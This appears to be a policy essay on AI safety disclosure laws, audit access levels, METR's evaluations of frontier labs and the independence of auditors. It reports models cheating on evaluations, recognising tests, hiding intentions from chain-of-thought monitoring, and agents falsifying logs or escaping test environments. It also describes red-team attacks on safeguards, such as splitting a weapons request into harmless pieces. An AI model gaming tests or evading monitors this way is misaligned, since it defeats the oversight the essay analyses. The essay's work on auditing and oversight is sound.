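SB 53 protects covered employees, who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for certain disclosures if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to whoever made a report. Every quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, except that a director accused in a report does not receive it.

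If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This burden of proof would matter in a dispute like the one over the three people OpenAI dismissed in October, where the two sides disagree about the reason.

The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring could have relied on it if they were covered employees with reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, outside researchers or the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the summaries that an employee might want to correct.

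Someone who has only a doubt gets less protection. The security researcher's memo in the hypothetical file does not amount to evidence of a substantial danger, and the company had not clearly broken the law unless the framework required the longer test.

Illinois copied much of this section and added its own emergency agency to the list of recipients, but it left out California's rule on the burden of proof. The clause that exempts employees' reports from public records requests also mistakenly cites Section 30 instead of Section 20, which contains the whistleblower protections. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature intended, but an employee worried about exposure may not want to rely on that.

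New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on general labour law. The Future of Privacy Forum found protection against retaliation in the June draft of the federal bill, but the sponsors' summary of the July version lists no such section. If Congress passed that version, it would override the states' reporting duties without adding protection for the employees best placed to notice a false report. It is unclear whether California's protections would survive.

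### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

Little public evidence shows whether companies obey these laws, and New York's duties and most of Illinois's have yet to begin. In early 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disagreed about what the framework required. A law that makes companies follow their own policies will produce many such disputes and gives companies a reason to write those policies vaguely.

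California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on laws more general than SB 53. This suggests that SB 53, despite its higher penalties, is of limited use even in the most serious case so far.

Studies of published frameworks assess what companies promise but don't check whether they keep those promises. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists passages from companies' public documents that match each measure in a draft of the code. Lily Stelling and three co-authors later scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and no company scored above 35%.

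Anthropic knew that outsiders were watching when it narrowed its published commitment to pause, although supporters of disclosure argue that such scrutiny makes companies behave better. SB 53 would not have prevented this, because it lets a company change its framework first and publish the new version and a justification up to 30 days later.

Outsiders also need to know that the information is true. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group predicted that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 largely matched this prediction. The public learned from The New York Times, not from any required report, that OpenAI's executives had received warnings about monitoring.

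SB 53's penalties are not much of a threat either. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law treats as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law's penalty clause does not apply to them. The federal bill would be tougher on long concealment, since a company that hid something for 90 days could be fined $90 million.

Disclosure alone does little to constrain a company, but it works better when regulators and courts can use it to hold the company to what it has said. California, for example, could hardly accuse OpenAI of breaking its own policies and misleading the public if the company had never said anything.

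### Objections

Companies may object that disclosure laws force them to speak, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court gave states considerable freedom to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. Courts give businesses more protection against being forced to express opinions. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws. One required social media companies to report how they define and handle content such as hate speech, and the other required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children.

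A frontier developer could argue that SB 53 also forces it to give opinions on a controversial subject, the danger of its own products. This argument is reasonable against a requirement to explain why a company considers a risk acceptable, but much weaker against a requirement to disclose test scores, incident dates and the names of outside testers. Confidential filing would not necessarily solve the problem, since the assessments of harm to children were meant for officials and not for publication. Legislatures would reduce the legal risk by requiring existing results and records instead of new statements of opinion. SB 53 provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives.

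Another objection is that secrets will leak. A company operating everywhere may soon have to send sensitive reports to three states and the AI Office, and spies and criminals could target every copy. The state laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. In California and Illinois, only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. The FRONTIER bill would replace the three state recipients with one federal office, but any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports, so the number of copies might grow. Sending less would be better protection, since a regulator does not need a working attack or a model's weights in its own files. Its staff can read the most dangerous material on the company's premises.

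The complaint that disclosure becomes box-ticking is harder to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois law, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. They may have approved because they already did most of what it requires. The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Writing a common practice into law still has some value, because it binds companies that had not adopted the practice and stops the others from quietly dropping it.

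But a company can satisfy a duty to describe its "approach" with almost any description. Regulators could instead require a list of every test the company ran on a model, with the score, the threshold, the time allowed and any written objection from staff. The Under Secretary could take a step toward this under the FRONTIER bill by setting minimum requirements for frameworks, and New York's office could try it through its rules. Under such a requirement, the hypothetical company would have to report the memo of 4 March, or leave it out and risk a penalty if the researcher who wrote it told the attorney general.

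## What an examiner must be able to see

Even a complete list of test scores doesn't show how the company built its tests or whether customers use the version of the model that the company tested. To find out, an examiner has to test the model and look inside the company. The access level is how deeply the examiner may look, and it limits what anyone can conclude.

Suppose a company claims that its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with making a biological weapon. It has trained the model to refuse such requests, and a separate software filter reads each exchange and blocks dangerous ones. In the company's test, the two safeguards together stopped 1,980 of 2,000 requests. The claim reports this result accurately and honestly, but it may still mislead readers.

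### Six kinds of access

The shallowest access is to query the released model as a customer would. Researchers call this black-box access because the examiner sees only what goes in and what comes out. It is much better for disproving a claim than for proving one, since a single dangerous answer shows a gap in the safeguards. If the safeguards stop all 300 of an examiner's requests, and those requests are a random sample of real attempts, the examiner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of attempts would succeed. But nobody can randomly sample what future attackers will type. The examiner also can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped a request, or whether the company has recognised the examiner's account and made the filter stricter for it.

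An examiner with access to versions of the model that have fewer safeguards can measure each safeguard separately. With the filter off, the model might refuse only 70% of harmful requests, so a single flaw in the filter could let the other 30% through. If the refusals are removed too, the examiner can learn whether the model's answers would help someone make a weapon. If they wouldn't, it hardly matters whether the safeguards stop 99% of attempts or 50%. These tests show the worst case, but not how often real attackers would reach it.

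White-box access lets the examiner inspect a model's weights and its internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The examiner can retrain a copy to see how easily its refusals can be removed, which matters if someone steals the weights. The examiner can also look for sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. However, methods for reading internal activity are immature, so failing to find a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one. The weights also contain no information about any filter the company runs outside the model.

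The training and evaluation records would show the examiner what is wrong with the 99% figure. Of the 2,000 requests, 1,900 were crude demands for instructions, and the safeguards stopped every one. Skilled testers had disguised the other 100, and the safeguards stopped only 80 of those. The safeguards' success rate against skilled users is therefore 80%. If each disguised attempt had an independent one-in-five chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the company might ban the account after the third, but nobody could learn any of this from the 99% figure alone. The records still don't cover anything the company never tested, and an examiner may not notice that some files are missing.

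Decision records show what managers did with the results. Suppose drug companies complained that the filter blocked legitimate questions, and a manager loosened it for business customers after the launch. The 99% figure came from testing the strict setting, so it no longer describes the product those customers use. The examiner could learn from the file who approved the change and whether that person knew the company was still publishing the old figure. The examiner would have to test the looser filter to find out how many attacks it misses.

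In interviews, staff can describe things that nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention that the filter sometimes lets requests through unchecked when the servers are busy. But people forget, protect colleagues or fear for their jobs, and few know the whole system. The examiner should treat the remark as a lead and check it against the server logs.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The cost estimates are very rough.

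| Level | Time and cost | Scope | Typical access | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system and the decisions about it | Black-box queries to several versions, with filters on or off; written reasoning; a few internal documents; interviews about governance | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true |
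| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | One or more systems, and the company's wider practices | Some model internals; versions without any safeguards; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Sound in the areas sampled, if the company is not actively deceiving the auditors |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Potentially everything the company does | Weights of all models; training data; continuous monitoring; internal messages about safety; all relevant staff | Very likely correct, barring sophisticated deception |
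| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including the hardware | Logs that reveal tampering; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams | Correct even if a well-resourced company is trying to cheat |

An AAL-1 team would attack the safeguards itself and might find a disguised request that works. But it would have few internal documents and might never learn how the company put together its 2,000 requests. If its attacks failed, the team could honestly report only that it had found no reliable way past the safeguards in, say, three weeks.

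An AAL-2 team would rerun a sample of the company's tests and read the logs, so it ought to notice the 1,900 easy requests. It would also check that the model it tested matches the one customers use. It could still miss the looser filter if its sample did not include that decision. AAL-3 auditors would review such a change as it happened, and their certificate would be suspended automatically until they had done so.

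AAL-4 is meant for auditors who must assume that the company may be hiding something, such as a secret copy of the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the verification of arms control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

An audit can also be right about one product but wrong about the company as a whole. The 99% covers one product, but the company may run research models with no filter, or supply a special version to a large customer. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. A patient attacker could also split a weapons project into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate chats, each of which would pass the filter. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors, so they want auditors to examine the whole company.

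Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits, but the case for AAL-2 does not depend on their judgment. A government that wants to check a safety decision needs the decision records and enough interviews to learn how staff decide in practice, and AAL-1 provides little of either. In January 2026, they judged that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

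### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may refuse a request it would answer for a real user. The 99% would then be too high even if the company had chosen its requests perfectly. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model might recognise those too.

A model's behaviour can greatly distort a test, as METR (2026) found when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled human, that it completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and considered neither figure reliable. It also observed the model reasoning about the test environment.

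METR found the openness of this misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches crude cheating may also catch something worse. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. An outsider who can only query the model can't tell a safer model from one that hides its misbehaviour better. METR concluded that the usual tests before release cannot settle this question, which requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

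Internal records are useful here because they cover ordinary work, when the model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. To check the 99% figure, an examiner could collect real requests that staff later judged dangerous and count how many the model answered. If the safeguards did much worse than in the test, the model might be recognising tests, or real attackers might be more skilled than the testers. The examiner could help distinguish between these explanations by sending the same requests to the model again in an obvious test.

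Training records would also let an examiner check that a company had not trained a model against its chain of thought. If a company punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding this kind of training.

The logs need protection, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of their own actions. In October, METR urged companies to treat the tools that record what agents do as critical to security. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR has also called for independent investigations in which outsiders can run the models involved and analyse their training data.

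### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Most outside evaluators have worked with much less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that they got days rather than weeks for their evaluations, inconsistent access to models, and limited information that they often could not verify. The UK's AI Security Institute had too little time to finish testing Astra.

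METR has published unusually detailed accounts of the terms it works under. In 2025 it mostly evaluated single models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six reports made in partnership with developers that year, but only two for 2026, when METR did more work on companies' internal risks.

In its August 2025 public report on GPT-5, METR left out some details of an "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. Lucas Sato of METR said none of these redactions affected its conclusions. That October, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. For this review, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees.

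When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company provided similar material: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR used this evidence again when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

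Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chain of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that none of the four could veto publication, but any participant could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. Participants could also redact their own private information. METR admits that it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that its need for good relations with companies influenced its choices.

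The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol in June were stricter. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the unedited chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire, but its lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

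Evaluators have also tested companies' internal safeguards. In March, a METR employee published the results of three weeks of attacks on part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October, one employee from METR and another from Redwood Research did the same for OpenAI's system. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. An evaluator who could only query a released model could not have found them.

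From 12 August to 29 October, METR carried out the deepest assessment so far, studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

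Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence they are missing.

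This work also turned up a real claim that was accurate but easy to misread. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

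Anthropic had an honest basis for its public wording, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the figure was. The difference matters because companies use such estimates to judge whether they have reached a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

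Anthropic widened METR's access while METR was still studying the pace of research at the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools, but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

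Five days later METR published a much lighter review, begun under the old terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it removed nothing. A reader who knew only that METR had "reviewed" both parts of the August report would not know how much the evidence behind the two reviews differed.

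Other evaluators may get different terms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to deeper audits.

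### A legal right to evaluate

METR received only what the companies agreed to share. After the attack on Hugging Face, two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, the only people who had examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They argued that no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony.

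Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act already allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The office can do this if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether a company is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

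The European Commission can demand access to a company's model through its programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. It must give reasons and set a deadline, and it can fine a company that refuses. Article 91 separately lets the Commission demand documents and information.

To check the 99% figure, the AI Office could first request the test records. After finding the 100 disguised requests in them, it could demand access to the model and send disguised requests of its own. It would probably also want a version with the filter off. The words "technical means" seem broad enough to cover that, though a company might dispute it.

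Neither article expressly gives officials a right to interview employees or work inside the company. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so the AI Office probably could not have demanded access to it.

### Security and trade secrets

The fear that secrets will leak applies to examiners as well as regulators. METR, for example, had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that no sensitive information got out, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier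 developers have also had research secrets stolen.

The simplest protection is for examiners to work on the company's premises or on locked-down, company-issued computers, without taking away a copy of the weights. An evaluator can also run private tests on a private model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that keeps each side from seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

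Logging every file an examiner opens makes a leak easier to trace. But a company that can read the log learns what the examiner is looking for and could prepare for the next test. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company cannot observe or influence the auditors' work. A regulator could keep the log and show it to the company only after a suspected leak.

Another precaution is to limit how much any one examiner knows. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. A government could require security clearances for the most dangerous material, such as details of a working biological attack. Clearances would slow hiring and exclude some foreign experts, so it makes sense to require them for particular files rather than the whole audit.

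Trade secrets need limits on use as well as access, because an examiner who has seen one company's training methods could help a competitor. Companies planning a merger handle the same problem by letting a "clean team" study the other side's confidential information and keeping its members out of decisions in which they could exploit it. An audit contract can similarly require examiners to use what they learn only for the audit, and make them liable if they break the rule.

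These measures protect secrets during an audit, but the dispute at Anthropic was about what METR could publish afterwards. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. An official with the full report could judge whether each redaction protected a real secret, as with redacted disclosures.

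If a company still refuses to show something without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may do, with arbitration if the two sides disagree. If the company in the example withheld its test records, the auditors could report that it had refused to let them check the 99% figure, without having to prove that the figure was misleading.

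## Who should do the examining

The choice of examiner matters as much as the terms of access. An auditor hired by an AI company may not get the next contract after reporting that the company withheld its test records. A government official does not face that risk, but may not know enough about AI to notice that the records are missing.

The examiner could be an auditor the company employs, an outside auditor it hires, a private body the government licenses, or government staff, either visiting or permanently based on site. The table gives a rough judgement of how each would usually perform.

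| Examiner | Independence | Expertise | Access | Speed | Ability to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Weak, though they report to the board | Strong on the company's own systems | Potentially everything | Days | Almost none |
| Auditors hired by the company | Weak to moderate, since the company can hire someone else next time | Strong in places, but few firms know both AI and auditing | Whatever the contract allows | Weeks to months | Whatever the contract allows |
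| Licensed verification organisations | Moderate, or good if the company cannot choose them | As high as the licence requires | Good if the law guarantees it | Weeks to months | Good if the law requires it |
| Visiting government staff | Good towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Uneven, because companies pay more | Voluntary in the US and UK | Weeks | Limited by secrecy and goodwill |
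| Resident government staff | Same, but they may grow too close to the company | Improves with time on site | Continuous | Hours to days | Limited by secrecy |

Internal auditors check the rest of the company and report directly to its board. Gomez and colleagues note that listed companies and financial firms routinely have internal auditors, who can in principle see everything. An internal auditor at OpenAI could have tested whether warnings from the staff who handled alerts reached the people leading incident response, and might have discovered before July that some did not.

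Gomez and colleagues say that auditing the model itself gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly and the work can delay a release. Audits of governance, which check things like who can stop a launch, are cheaper, stay valid for longer and barely slow development. Gomez and colleagues also describe a mixed arrangement in which a permanent Chief Audit Executive brings in outside specialists and decides how much sensitive material each one sees.

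The weakness of internal audit is that its findings go only to the board. Directors need not publish them and may not be able to act on them. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so directors who overrule him can lose their seats.

### The government's testers in Washington

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main civilian examiner of AI models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and directed it towards standards and national security.

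OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to CAISI since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do so in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. By then the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models the public has never seen. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards so evaluators can find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, automate a cyberattack or act on its own in ways that would be hard to control.

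This is better access than most private evaluators get, but CAISI has no legal right to any of it. The companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time, and the office cannot demand documents or block a release. A company that discovered a dangerous ability in its own model could legally release the model without submitting it. CAISI's main leverage is that a company seen to be hiding something might provoke Congress into passing a law, though according to The Next Web, the administration's preference for light regulation weakens that threat.

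The office is also small. The Next Web put its staff at fewer than 200, or fewer than 40 for each of the five companies even if nobody worked on standards or administration. Collin Burns, recruited from the industry as director, gave up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, but the White House pushed him out after four days. Chris Fall replaced him.

Burns's connection with Anthropic was reportedly the reason. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Burns had just left Anthropic and did have a conflict of interest, but a cooling-off period or a rule keeping him out of decisions about the company could have dealt with it. The episode also shows that government examiners are not fully independent. The government may be a company's customer,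 its opponent in a dispute, or both, so the company may reasonably wonder whether an unfavourable finding is really about the model.

### The September commitment and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, did not sign.

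The two-page document describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
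- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The structure is sensible. It resembles how large banks organise their controls, and the external auditor reports to directors as well as to the managers whose work is under review. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

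But Trump called the agreement only "morally binding", and no one announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for anyone to come in and examine them. He concluded that companies should police themselves, but the difficulty is a good reason to train more examiners. Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start.

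Early in October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which was to include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, names its leader as the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. On 3 December, after a meeting between the task force and the six companies, the White House published the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

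| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check its compliance |

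The deadlines come in an awkward order. A company has four weeks to choose an auditor, but the choice is due a month before the company needs even minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could help write the standards in January, but would then be judging its own work. The last deadline is only an aim, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The larger gaps are in the commitment itself. It does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, adds that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty, which Görgen (2026),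 in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticises. A commentator at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the framework in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves questions of governance unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

A company that claims its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon could hire an auditor to check only that the figure matches its test results. The auditor would confirm the figure, the board committee would receive a clean report, and the company would have kept its promise, without anyone learning that most of the requests in the test were easy to block.

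### When the company pays the auditor

Critics argue that company-paid audits have an inherent conflict of interest. The company chooses the auditor, negotiates what the audit covers, pays for it and decides whether to hire the same firm again. An auditor known for being strict will lose work to a more lenient competitor. Audits of AI involve many close calls, and an auditor who wants to keep a client can settle each of them in the client's favour without lying.

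The best evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

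The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging a safety decision. But the vaguer standards for safety decisions should make lenient auditing a worse problem, since nobody can easily catch a lenient auditor by repeating the measurement.

Defenders of company-paid audits reply that an auditor's reputation is its main asset. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden enormous debts. The case also suggests that reputation is not enough, since the risk of ruin did not make Andersen strict in time with a client that had paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. An AI auditor might collect fees for years before a failure exposed its mistakes.

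An evaluator that depends on invitations has much the same conflict of interest as one that depends on fees. METR, for example, was concerned about how a harsh report might affect future invitations. Changing who pays would not remove this conflict by itself, but a legal right of access would.

Desai proposes remedies that companies could adopt now. Auditors would disclose their commercial ties before starting, work to defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review, and some would seek formal accreditation. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from these rules. The rules are still worth having because, for example, an auditor that helped design a company's safeguards would have to say so before assessing them. Readers of any resulting report would need to know about ties such as the partnership between Anthropic and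 Accenture.

Disclosure still leaves the company free to pick its auditor. After Enron, Congress went further with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law set up a public board to inspect accounting firms, barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and limited the lead partner on an audit to five consecutive years. It also made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

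A government could adapt the stricter Gujarat rules. It could collect a fee from every frontier developer, pay auditors from the pooled money and assign them to developers at random. Even with only four qualified audit firms, this would stop a developer from choosing a lenient one. Government testers could then repeat part of one in five audits, chosen at random, and publish how often their results differed from the auditors'.

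Smaller developers can fairly object to the cost of an examination. Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for them would leave gaps in the market, so fees should rise with the size of the company and the risk of its models.

### Licensing the auditors

Representative Obernolte's FRONTIER bill would let the federal government decide who may audit AI developers by licensing private bodies called independent verification organisations. Companies would publish redacted versions of the resulting reports. Illinois already requires a yearly outside audit, so a federal licence would mostly change who may carry it out.

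Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, a government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve those outcomes. AI companies must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails.

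Competition would reward private regulators for finding cheaper and better tests, and they could pay salaries that no ministry can match. But AI companies might choose the most lenient regulators, as happened with credit ratings before the financial crisis of 2008. American regulators had officially recognized a few rating agencies, which made their ratings more valuable, but the agencies' income came from the banks that issued the securities they rated. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

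Licensing works only if the licensing authority can tell a good audit from a bad one. To do that, it needs the full reports, the auditors' working papers and enough technical staff to redo some of the tests. The FRONTIER bill has a serious defect, because its clauses conflict on whether the Under Secretary receives the full audit report. An official who sees only the redacted version could not tell from it that an auditor had been too lenient with a client.

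A licence also has to specify the right skills. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers work, from assurance professionals, who know how to test controls and weigh evidence. Neither group can do the whole job. Checking the 99% figure takes an evaluator who can write a disguised request and an assurance professional who thinks to ask which version of the filter customers have. The accountants' professional body AICPA and a company called AIUC recently combined an established examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A licensing authority could require every audit team to include both kinds of specialist.

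### Government evaluators who visit and those who stay

The UK's AI Security Institute has gone furthest in building technical expertise inside a government. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the department for science and technology, and renamed it in February 2025. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, states that it "is not a regulator". The institute tests models, often before release, studies how to strengthen safeguards, and advises ministers.

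Early on, the institute hired from the companies it now tests. Its first chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By December 2025 the institute had evaluated more than 30 advanced models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes unfavorable findings from the institute, which suggests that a government body can be candid and still be invited to test models.

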